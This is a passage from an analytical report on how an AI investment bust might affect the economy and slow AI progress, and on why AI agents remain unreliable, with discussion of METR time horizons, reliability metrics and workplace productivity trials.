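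In one case, an AI company's shares initially fell after a technical advance rather than a failure. On 1 December, Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical way to solve mathematical problems on which encryption depends. Its shares fell more than 4% before ending the day 4% higher, though a few hours of trading prove little.

By early December the fall in share prices had not become an investment bust, because capex had not dropped. Spending in the third quarter was a record, and Microsoft's $5 billion reduction in its plans for 2026 reflected late deliveries. Amazon and Alphabet said they would spend considerably more in 2027. But the companies announced these plans in October, before the worst of the fall, and may have changed their minds since. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a capex cut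 within six months.

Borrowing had become more expensive, at least for risky borrowers. Jefferies reported in early November that companies were paying a larger premium over government borrowing rates, that insurance against their defaults cost more, and that investors seemed less willing to finance AI projects. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thought the capital spending race might peak in 2026 or at least pause. Even so, on 1 December Amazon was seeking $13 billion through convertible notes, which are bonds that holders can exchange for shares, and the data centre company Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease with a developer of frontier models.

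Higher yields make new loans less likely, but a few deals and bond prices are not enough to tell whether total lending fell. The next firm evidence on capital spending should come with the companies' fourth-quarter results, when Alphabet has promised to give details of its 2027 spending.

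## What a bust would do to the economy and to AI development

If companies cut their spending on data centres, the harm to the wider economy would depend mostly on how many loans went bad, and the harm to AI development mostly on whether researchers could keep finding better algorithms while compute grew slowly.

### How losses would spread

Falling share prices make households poorer, so they spend less. Shares make up about 35% of US households' net wealth, compared with 26% at the height of the dot-com bubble, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarised by the Greek business site Sofokleous10. *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a 2025 warning from Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that a crash on the scale of 2000 could destroy more than $20 trillion of US household wealth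 and $15 trillion belonging to foreign investors. As a rule of thumb, households spend about three cents less a year for each dollar they lose. At that rate, a $20 trillion loss would cut US spending by $600 billion a year, or nearly 2% of the country's output. Brief falls matter much less. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week of November, according to Mint (2026), but few households change their spending over a loss that might reverse within a month.

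AI investment adds to economic growth only when it rises from one year to the next. Barclays estimates that it provided a quarter of US growth over the past year, which would be roughly 0.6 percentage points. That contribution would disappear if companies kept spending the same amount each year, and a cut would subtract from growth. Builders, power companies and makers of cooling equipment would lose orders first.

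Much of the equipment is imported, however, so part of the loss would fall on Taiwan, South Korea and other exporters. Trade in AI goods grew 29% between 2023 and 2025, while total world trade grew 8.3%, the IMF's chief economist Silvana Tenreyro said in *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). Without AI goods, world trade would have grown only 4.6%.

A bust could do the most damage through credit, because lenders who lose money on AI may stop lending to companies that have nothing to do with it. The Bank of England expects large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. Private credit is a less visible risk, because some US private credit funds let borrowers postpone interest until the loan falls due, which can hide trouble for years. The OECD's *Economic Outlook 2026* (June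 2026) estimates that banks and other lenders had $410–540 billion of loans to these funds as a whole in 2024.

The length of the loans makes this worse, because many AI borrowers will still owe money on chips that are no longer worth running. The European Central Bank (ECB) described this mismatch in November, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. The ECB also estimated that in mid-2026 the largest technology companies had over $4 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets, much more than the debts on their balance sheets.

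Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School estimates that a collapse now would cause about $50 billion of losses on data centre loans, which the financial system could absorb. He estimates losses of $2 trillion if borrowing keeps growing as expected and the collapse comes in about two years. The second figure looks high, because it is almost half of the $4.2 trillion that the five largest builders may spend by the end of 2029, and more expensive borrowing has made such rapid growth in debt less likely. But even a tenth of it, $200 billion, would be four times his estimate for a collapse now.

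Governments would also collect less tax on capital gains, employees' shares and construction wages, and pay more in unemployment benefits. After the dot-com crash, US federal income tax receipts from individuals fell by about a fifth between the 2000 and 2003 fiscal years, though tax cuts caused part of that. US government debt held by investors now exceeds 100% of GDP, compared with about 35% before the 2008 crisis, so Congress would have less room to borrow in response to a slump.

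### The official scenarios

Three institutions have put numbers on a bust or something close to one.

| Institution | What goes wrong | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026 | AI investment falls sharply after disappointing productivity or profits, and asset prices drop steeply | World GDP 1.1% lower by 2028, US output 1.8% lower |
| OECD, December 2026 | Energy prices stay high, world share prices fall further and investors demand more compensation for risk | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |
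| Bank of England, July 2026 | AI shares fall sharply and the stress spreads to other markets | UK GDP up to 2.2% lower |

The IMF's scenario is the closest to a pure investment bust. Spread evenly over two years, a 1.1% loss would reduce world growth in 2027 from the expected 3.4% to about 2.9%. Petya Koeva Brooks, a deputy director of the IMF's research department, said growth would probably stay above the levels associated with a global recession. The IMF's main forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). A bust would therefore look worse compared with a continued boom than it does against that forecast.

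The OECD's forecast of 3.3% world growth in both 2027 and 2028 assumes that companies sustain their AI investment, according to TASS's *OECD raises 2026 global GDP growth forecast to 3.2%* (2026). The simulated losses add up to about 1.3% by 2028, but they include the effect of expensive energy as well as that of an AI bust. In The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026), the OECD's chief economist Stefano Scarpetta says that if returns on AI come slowly, falling prices could make it hard for borrowers to refinance. Some could then default, passing losses to leveraged investors, private credit funds and banks.

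A country can lose a good deal from an AI bust even if it had little of the boom. Britain has few large AI companies, so the Bank of England's figure of 2.2% is surprisingly big, though LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) gives it as an upper estimate. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, falling share prices account for about 36% of the effect in the Bank's models, or 0.8 points, and turmoil in bond markets for nearly half.

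In July, the Bank of England also noted that hedge funds were borrowing considerably more to buy shares and that leveraged funds for small investors were growing rapidly. Both kinds of fund may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. The Bank found little evidence at the time that AI companies' borrowing was crowding out other borrowers. By the November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its main concern was that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one market was more likely to reach others. UK markets had nonetheless coped well with that autumn's swings.

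Press accounts of the ECB's November review give figures for the euro area's exposure but no estimate of lost output. US technology and AI companies make up 16–26% of the shares held by non-bank investors, depending on the type of investor. Euro area banks look much safer. In September, 2.2% of their loans were bad, a record low, and the ECB considers them "well positioned" to absorb shocks, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

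All these estimates come from models that economists fitted to ordinary times. Such models handle a fall in wealth or investment fairly well but are weaker on panics, when lenders cannot tell who is solvent and stop lending to anyone. The official figures are therefore less reliable for a bust that comes with a credit crisis than for one that does not. This limitation matters because AI-linked companies now make up a large part of both the stock and credit markets, according to the IMF, as The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports.

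### Whether there would be a recession

The economist Paul Krugman argues that if AI is a bubble, its collapse "will almost surely cause a recession", probably a worse one than followed the 1990s technology boom. He also expects a slow recovery, with several years of high unemployment, even if the recession itself is short.

Jason Furman of Harvard University, by contrast, estimates that even a 30% fall in share prices combined with a complete halt to data centre construction would not necessarily cause a recession in the United States, partly because so much of the equipment is imported. The IMF's numbers lie between the two views. If the 1.8% loss were spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, US growth would slow from 2.3% to about 1.4% in 2027. If nearly all of it came in one year, the economy would barely grow that year, and a few months of contraction would be likely.

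The disagreement is largely about credit and what governments could do. In 2001 the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. In December 2026, with inflation high, traders expected it to raise rates. It could cut them instead in a crisis, but long-term rates might stay high if investors were worried about government debt. That supports Krugman, who expects the policy response to be inadequate. Van Nieuwerburgh's $50 billion estimate supports Furman, at least for a bust that comes soon.

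Krugman's claim about slow recovery has better support than his near-certainty about a recession. The 2001 US recession lasted only eight months, but unemployment kept rising until mid-2003, when it reached 6.3%. Workers and capital had gone into an industry that no longer needed them, and moving them elsewhere took time.

### Railways, fibre and chips

British investors in the 1840s bought shares in hundreds of new railway companies, many of which planned competing lines. Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of track in 1846. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost roughly two-thirds of their value by 1850. Companies abandoned about a third of the authorised mileage.

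Railway construction continued well after share prices peaked. Spending peaked in 1847, at nearly 7% of national income, because shareholders had paid only a deposit and companies could demand the rest as the work went on. Many families had to sell other assets to meet these demands. The large cloud companies' purchase commitments could similarly keep spending up for a year or two after investors lose faith. The railway shareholders' money did at least build something useful. Britain had around 2,000 miles of railway in 1844 and 6,000 by 1850, and trains ran on much of that track for more than a century.

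The telecommunications bust of the early 2000s is closer to the present case. The Nasdaq lost almost 80% of its value and the S&P 500 about half. The network owners WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and the equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lost about 99% of their share value. In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, Onwurah, now a British member of parliament, recalls working as an engineer for a firm that made equipment to increase internet network capacity. The firm often gave customers the money to buy its products, which worked until the boom ended and the firm collapsed. Onwurah sees the same circular financing in AI, with larger debts.

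The telecommunications companies left behind fibre-optic cable, most of which initially lay unused. New owners bought it cheaply and used it for decades. Over time, engineers could also send far more data through the same fibre by putting better equipment at each end. Railway companies likewise ran faster locomotives on existing routes.

Chips age much faster. If new hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, a three-year-old chip is worth at most 41% of its original price, and a ten-year-old chip at most 5%. The true values are lower because old chips use more electricity for the same work and also wear out. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that a glut of three-year-old chips would help newcomers challenge large companies that can afford the latest ones.

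Some of the money goes into buildings, which will last much longer than the chips. Other customers could also use the power lines, especially the long-distance ones, although equipment that serves a single data centre may be useless without it. An AI bust would probably still leave less of lasting value per dollar than the railway and fibre busts did, unless one counts the trained models and the research, which do not wear out.

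### From money to capability

A simple calculation gives a first idea of how a bust would affect AI progress. If training compute grows by a factor *c* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *a*, the time needed for a thousandfold increase in effective compute is:

*T* = ln 1000 / ln(*c* × *a*)

Effective compute, which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms, grew very roughly a thousandfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms add a threefold gain, another thousandfold increase takes about 2.6 years. If developers stopped increasing their training budgets, compute would grow only as fast as hardware became cheaper, at about 1.35 times a year. With the same gain from algorithms, effective compute would then grow roughly fourfold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 4.9 years.

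The figure for hardware is the most reliable. Epoch AI's researchers found in 2022 that computation per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years for graphics chips in general and every 2.1 years for those common in AI research, which means yearly gains of 1.33 and 1.40 times. The fivefold growth in compute describes the recent past well, though it may not last even without a bust. The gain from algorithms is by far the least certain, so the table covers the full range of estimates:

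| Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute grows 5 times a year | Compute grows 1.35 times | Compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.0 years | 7.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 3 times | 2.6 years | 4.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.0 years | 3.3 years | 3.9 years |

A bust would reduce budgets, not just hold them flat. A single cut does limited harm because it delays progress only once, whereas slower growth adds to the delay every year. If developers halved their training budgets and then held them steady, a thousandfold gain would take 5.4 years instead of 4.9. After a 90% cut, it would take 6.6 years.

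The world's stock of AI compute would not shrink straight away either. Suppose that spending on chips has grown by three-quarters a year and that the old chips keep running. If spending then halved, new chips would still add almost 40% to total compute in the first year, because each dollar buys more than before and most of the existing stock is recent. The bust would therefore affect developers' finances before it affected their training runs.

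### When algorithms depend on compute

All the results in the table assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate whatever happens to compute, which is doubtful. Researchers test ideas by training models, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the efficiency gains it could account for between 2012 and 2023 came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Efficiency improved far more slowly for small models. A field with little new compute might therefore find fewer improvements and get less from each one.

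*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, models how slower growth in compute could delay AI progress. In the model, a system's time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's own compute projection, in which growth slows even without a bust, AI would reach a one-month horizon at an 80% success rate seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

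On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.35 times a year is less than a fifth as fast as growth of five times a year. If algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take almost 14 years instead of 4.9.

Time horizons show the same contrast. Going from the one-week horizon that METR reported in November to a working month takes about two more doublings:

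- **The boom continues:** about eight months at the current pace.
- **Flat budgets, steady algorithmic progress:** about 16 months, if the horizon grows in step with the logarithm of effective compute.
- **Flat budgets, algorithmic progress that slows with compute:** nearly four years.

The last case is probably too pessimistic. Whitfill and his co-authors call their experimental evidence limited, and their model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute. Horizons have also grown faster since 2024, although growth in the compute of the largest training runs did not speed up to match. If reasoning and other new methods caused that change, growth in compute cannot explain the whole trend. But total research compute may have grown faster than the largest single training runs, in which case part of their argument would still hold. The 4.9-year figure is more likely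 to be too low than too high, because progress in algorithms very likely depends on compute to some extent.

### Who would carry on

Companies with other income would survive most easily. The five largest builders' operating cash still covers almost all of their capital spending, so they could keep building at close to the present pace without borrowing more if they gave up dividends and share buybacks. Their shareholders might not allow it, and a recession would reduce their advertising and cloud sales, but all five would stop building completely only if they chose to.

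Independent developers are more exposed, some more than others, and neoclouds would fare worst. If its customers stayed, Anthropic could probably keep training new models for some time on its revenue and the money it raised in November. A developer that relied on new investors each year would have to cut research first, because research brings in no money right away and paying customers need the chips.

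If a neocloud went bankrupt, a new owner who bought its chips cheaply would run them as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and upkeep, because the new owner would not have to repay the old owner's loans. Rental prices could then fall sharply. If they halved, a developer with a fixed budget could train with twice as much compute, which would otherwise take more than two years of hardware improvement. The thousandfold gain would arrive about six months sooner. Universities and small companies might gain most, as they rarely need the newest chips for experiments. The benefit would fade within a few years unless somebody kept buying new chips.

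Researchers might leave the industry. AI companies pay many of them partly in shares, which lose their appeal when prices collapse. Breaking up a team destroys knowledge that its members never wrote down, such as which training runs failed and why. But people who leave take ideas with them, and some of them would work on cheaper methods that the large companies had neglected.

Governments could also keep frontier research going. A large state could afford the $1–10 billion for a next-generation training run if it considered the technology important for defence, though no government is likely to replace everything that the large cloud companies spend, particularly with interest rates this high. China may have less to lose from a bust. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues that Chinese policy concentrates on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services instead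 of on frontier models for their own sake. If US companies cut back and Chinese ones did not, a bust could narrow the gap between them without stopping progress anywhere.

### Stop, delay or redirect

A bust would most likely delay AI progress by a few years and change its direction. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, flat budgets would add a little over two years to the time needed for each thousandfold gain in effective compute, and a deep initial cut would add another one or two. If algorithmic progress depended heavily on compute, the delay could exceed a decade. Users might then see something close to a plateau because researchers knew how to go further but could not pay for it.

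After a bust, developers would probably train smaller models, make existing ones cheaper to run, and favour products that customers would pay for within months. Much of that work is still undone. Less than 10% of people use AI daily for work, according to the OECD survey that Scarpetta cited, and most companies that have adopted it have not reorganised their work around it. A bust might also leave fewer, richer AI companies. Microsoft, Google and Amazon came out of the dot-com crash able to buy up rivals, and Onwurah blames that consolidation for their later dominance.

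Stopping progress altogether would take much more than a market crash. The large cloud companies would have to give up frontier training despite having the cash for it, the US and Chinese governments would both have to decline to fund it, and researchers would have to run out of ideas they could test on existing chips.

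## Products that stay unreliable

A developer that runs short of money needs products that customers will pay for soon, and customers pay most for work they do not have to check. AI's work could still need checking even if models improve and investors keep funding developers.

### More than average accuracy

Accuracy is the share of tasks that a system gets right. Reliability also depends on whether it gets the same tasks right each time, whether small changes throw it off, and whether users can tell when it is about to fail. Rabanser and colleagues took these ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

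Their measure of consistency differs from accuracy. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half of the time. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest has the same 50% accuracy as one with an even chance on every task, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. An employer could give the first agent the tasks it can do and stop checking its work, but would need to supervise the second on everything.

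Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change. Most agents still performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble for many of them, which matters because customers word the same request differently. One may ask to cancel a subscription and another to end a plan.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. An agent with good discrimination is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. If an agent claimed 70% confidence on every task and got 70% of them right, its calibration would be perfect, but its confidence wouldn't help users decide which answers to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on a test of customer service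 but not on one of open-ended research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Safety, in this narrow sense, combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Recent models broke fewer rules in the customer service test, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

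The evidence for all this is fairly thin. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, but the customer service test had only 26 tasks and the other had 165. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most surprisingly, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Greater capability must eventually bring consistency, however. If an agent's average accuracy *a* is at least 50%, its consistency cannot fall below (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is zero at 50% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Such accuracy is hard to reach on work that people want to hand over to agents.

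### How small errors add up

Long tasks make high accuracy difficult. Under the assumptions of Sinha and colleagues, that each step succeeds independently and the agent never repairs a mistake, the chance of finishing a task falls quickly as it gets longer:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

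To finish a 100-step task 80% of the time, an agent needs to get about 99.8% of steps right, which means making four to five times fewer errors than an agent that gets 99% right. To finish 95% of the time, it needs to make about twenty times fewer errors than the 99% agent.

Agents that correct their own mistakes can do better than the figures in the table. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Agents can also do worse, because an early mistake may make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues found this effect in models that did not reason before answering.

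### The 80% time horizon

METR's headline time horizon uses a 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that this threshold does not address reliable performance at all. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, and the ratio between the two is informative.

The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, so that each extra minute of human working time carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), and the ratio is:

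*T*₈₀ / *T*₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

Alternatively, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a long task as a stronger opponent rather than a longer chain of steps. As in chess ratings, the chance of success depends on the AI's strength relative to the task's. If difficulty is proportional to length, an AI with a 50% horizon of *H* completes a task of length *t* with probability *H*/(*H* + *t*), so the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is exactly 0.25.

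Measured ratios are mostly lower. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. On the same older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, which gives a ratio of about 0.09. Older models had roughly the same 80% horizon, so the new model was more likely to complete long tasks, but the length of task it could complete reliably had barely changed.

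The ratio may be this low because agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. Ord adopted this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, replacing his half-life model. But the same ratio can appear when tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, even if the failure rate within each task never changes. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. Its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes and its 50% horizon about 49, a ratio of 0.15.

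Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against task length cannot distinguish these explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. In the older release of METR's data, Zhao's test gave evidence against a falling failure rate for five frontier models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, so Ord's revised view is doubtful but not refuted.

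Repeated runs also show that much of the gap comes from tasks that an agent nearly always or almost never completes, rather than from luck. Zhao cites an estimate that the horizon for succeeding in all four of four runs half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard for the agent, each run would need an 84% chance of success, and on METR's typical curves the horizon would be five to nine times shorter. METR found the same pattern in GPT-5, which always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

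This is encouraging for employers, because they can learn by trial which jobs an agent handles well. It is less helpful when every job is different, because agents are still poor at predicting which open-ended tasks they will fail.

Newer horizon estimates are higher but less certain. Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That is almost nine times the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, so its 80% horizon is at most about a quarter as long.

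METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Nor can it be reliably inferred from the published values. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate would put the 99% horizon at about four minutes, whereas METR's type of curve, drawn through the two published values, would put it at about seven seconds.

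If the 80% and 50% horizons grow at the same pace, reliability is only delayed. METR's original paper found almost identical doubling times for the two, 204 and 207 days. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon trails its 50% horizon by 3.4 doublings. That would be a delay of about 14 months if horizons doubled every four months, or two years if they doubled every seven. If capabilities plateaued, the delay could be indefinite.

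Real work is also less forgiving than METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR itself lists how its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that goals at work often change along the way and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

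These differences help explain why Naam's estimates for work inside Google and OpenAI are so far below extrapolations from benchmarks. Another reason is that METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert in the subject might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would shrink his 41-fold and 33-fold gaps to about fourfold and threefold.

### When an unreliable tool is worth using

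A tool does not have to be reliable to be useful. It is worth using when this sum is positive:

time saved − cost of checking − (chance of a missed error × cost of that error)

The time saved should already allow for writing instructions and for repairing any errors the user catches.

Suppose a programmer whose time costs $60 an hour needs a script to draw charts for a meeting. Writing it by hand takes an hour. An agent needs five minutes of instructions and gets it wrong 20% of the time. Running the script and looking at the charts takes five minutes and reveals 95% of the errors, which take half an hour each to fix. A missed error costs $100 in embarrassment and rework. After the time spent on instructions and fixes, the agent saves $49 of time on average. Checking costs $5 and missed errors cost an average of $1, so the programmer gains about $43 per script.

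A hypothetical accounts clerk, also at $60 an hour, takes six minutes to enter a supplier's new bank details. An agent gets 98% of these entries right. Comparing an entry with the original documents takes four minutes and catches 90% of the errors, but each missed error sends $2,000 to the wrong account. Per entry, the agent saves just under $6, but checking costs $4 and missed errors cost an average of $4, so the net loss is about $2. Without checks, it would be $34.

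The agent with the bank details is the worse purchase even though it is ten times less likely to make a mistake, because its errors cost more and checking its work takes nearly as long as doing it. With checks, it would break even at about 99% accuracy. The company would be better off without the checks only above about 99.8%. In jobs like this, years of steady improvement might produce no benefit until accuracy crosses a threshold, and then the benefit would come quickly.

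The calculation assumes that people keep checking carefully, but attention lapses when errors are rare. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee meant to supervise it was watching a video on a phone. People can therefore miss a larger share of an agent's errors when the agent is more accurate.

METR has applied a similar comparison to AI research. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget below which an agent achieves a given improvement more cheaply than a person. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model and estimated horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of 1% and 1.5%, while people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%. The test covered only one highly optimised task, and METR considers the figure for human spending very uncertain.

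### Evidence from workplaces

In the best-known trial of AI at work, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

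METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Developers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, according to METR (2026). New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so a small slowdown remains possible for both groups.

The trial also had a serious selection problem. Some developers refused to work without AI, so the trial probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticises posts that presented the 18% as a proven gain. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, but cannot say by how much. The refusals are some evidence that developers value the tools, though the first trial showed that they can misjudge their own speed.

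Survey estimates are much larger. In May, METR (2026) reported that AI users estimated that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to two times as valuable. They also estimated that it had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different groups, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

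Measures of output lie between the trials and the surveys. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. Development sped up considerably in the projects that adopted Cursor, but only briefly. Their code remained more complex and triggered more automated warnings, which slowed later work.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Unreliable code is one possible cause, since somebody has to review and repair it. But if writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, doing it 2.8 times faster would also produce only about 30% more releases if nothing else changed. The figures alone therefore can't show whether the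 gap comes from unreliable code or from work that AI didn't speed up.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether agents can complete entire paid projects. It uses 240 freelance jobs in fields such as design, architecture and video, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. At launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the jobs. That score predates every model released in 2026, so it is a poor guide to current agents. It also doesn't separate lack of ability from lack of reliability.

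Company surveys show that AI use is growing, but not that more companies are profiting from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents that saw any effect on operating profit was 37%, no higher than a year earlier. These are managers' own reports, and a firm may not be able to separate the effect of AI from other changes that year. Even so, if employers could simply hand work over to AI, a year of better models and wider use should have raised the share seeing an effect on profit.

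### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most quoted evidence of failure is much weaker. Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *The GenAI Divide* (2025) that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 managers at conferences and reviewed about 300 public AI projects. None of these samples was random.

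The 95% also includes organisations that never ran a pilot, so it is not the failure rate of pilots. According to the report, 60% of organisations evaluated a custom AI tool, 20% reached a pilot and 5% reached full use with a measurable benefit. On those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. General chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations putting them to use.

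The report also counted benefits over only about six months and missed much of what employees gained from chatbots they used on their own. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion that existing tools fail because they do not learn and remember. Many other corporate software projects fail too, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the failure is specific to AI.

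### Faulty tools or slow firms

Defenders of AI products reply that reliability is improving and that companies adapt slowly to any new technology. Both points have some support. The 80% horizon has grown by a large factor, models are better calibrated and agents break fewer rules. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes giving AI hours of research and chart-making and getting the finished work back in minutes, but he also writes that "small gaps create large needs for humans".

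Electric motors are the usual precedent for slow adoption. US factories could buy electricity from the 1880s, but motors supplied less than 5% of their mechanical power in 1900 and about half by 1920. The economic historian Paul David argued that the large gains came only after owners redesigned their factories around the motors. AI may likewise bring large gains only after companies reorganise their work.

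The comparison is imperfect because motors did not need someone to check their work, as unreliable agents do. A company that reorganises around an unreliable agent may make matters worse by removing the people who would have caught its mistakes. If slow adaptation is the main obstacle, companies that have already reorganised should be spending much less on checking and earning more, whereas if unreliability is the main obstacle, they should still be checking nearly everything. None of the studies above measures this directly.

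### The precedent of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how long a product can stay unreliable. Google began testing them in 2009, and its co-founder Sergey Brin suggested in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. The cars already handled most driving well, but they kept failing in rare situations. In California, the company's test drivers had to take over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015. By 2018 they took over once every 11,000 miles, but the company still could not remove drivers everywhere. Human drivers in the United States travel roughly 500,000 miles for each crash that police record, although most takeovers would not have ended in a crash.

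Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. By April 2025 it was selling 250,000 rides a week in several cities, so it was plainly no longer a demonstration. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* notes that autonomous vehicles still need some human intervention.

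Waymo narrowed the gap partly by limiting the problem. It began in places it had mapped in detail and added cities one at a time, and remote staff could advise its cars on request. Companies can limit office agents similarly by giving them a small set of permitted actions and passing unusual cases to a person. This suits refunds and bookings much better than open-ended research, where the necessary steps can't be mapped out in advance.

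Office agents have a large advantage over self-driving cars because developers can sell unreliable agents while they work on better ones. An agent that drafts a report for someone to correct can earn money from the start, but a car that needs a trained supervisor in the driving seat saves a taxi company nothing. Self-driving companies therefore had to rely on investors' money, and many failed. Argo AI closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen withdrew their support, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's parent company had a profitable advertising business and could afford to keep funding it.

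## What the existing scenarios describe

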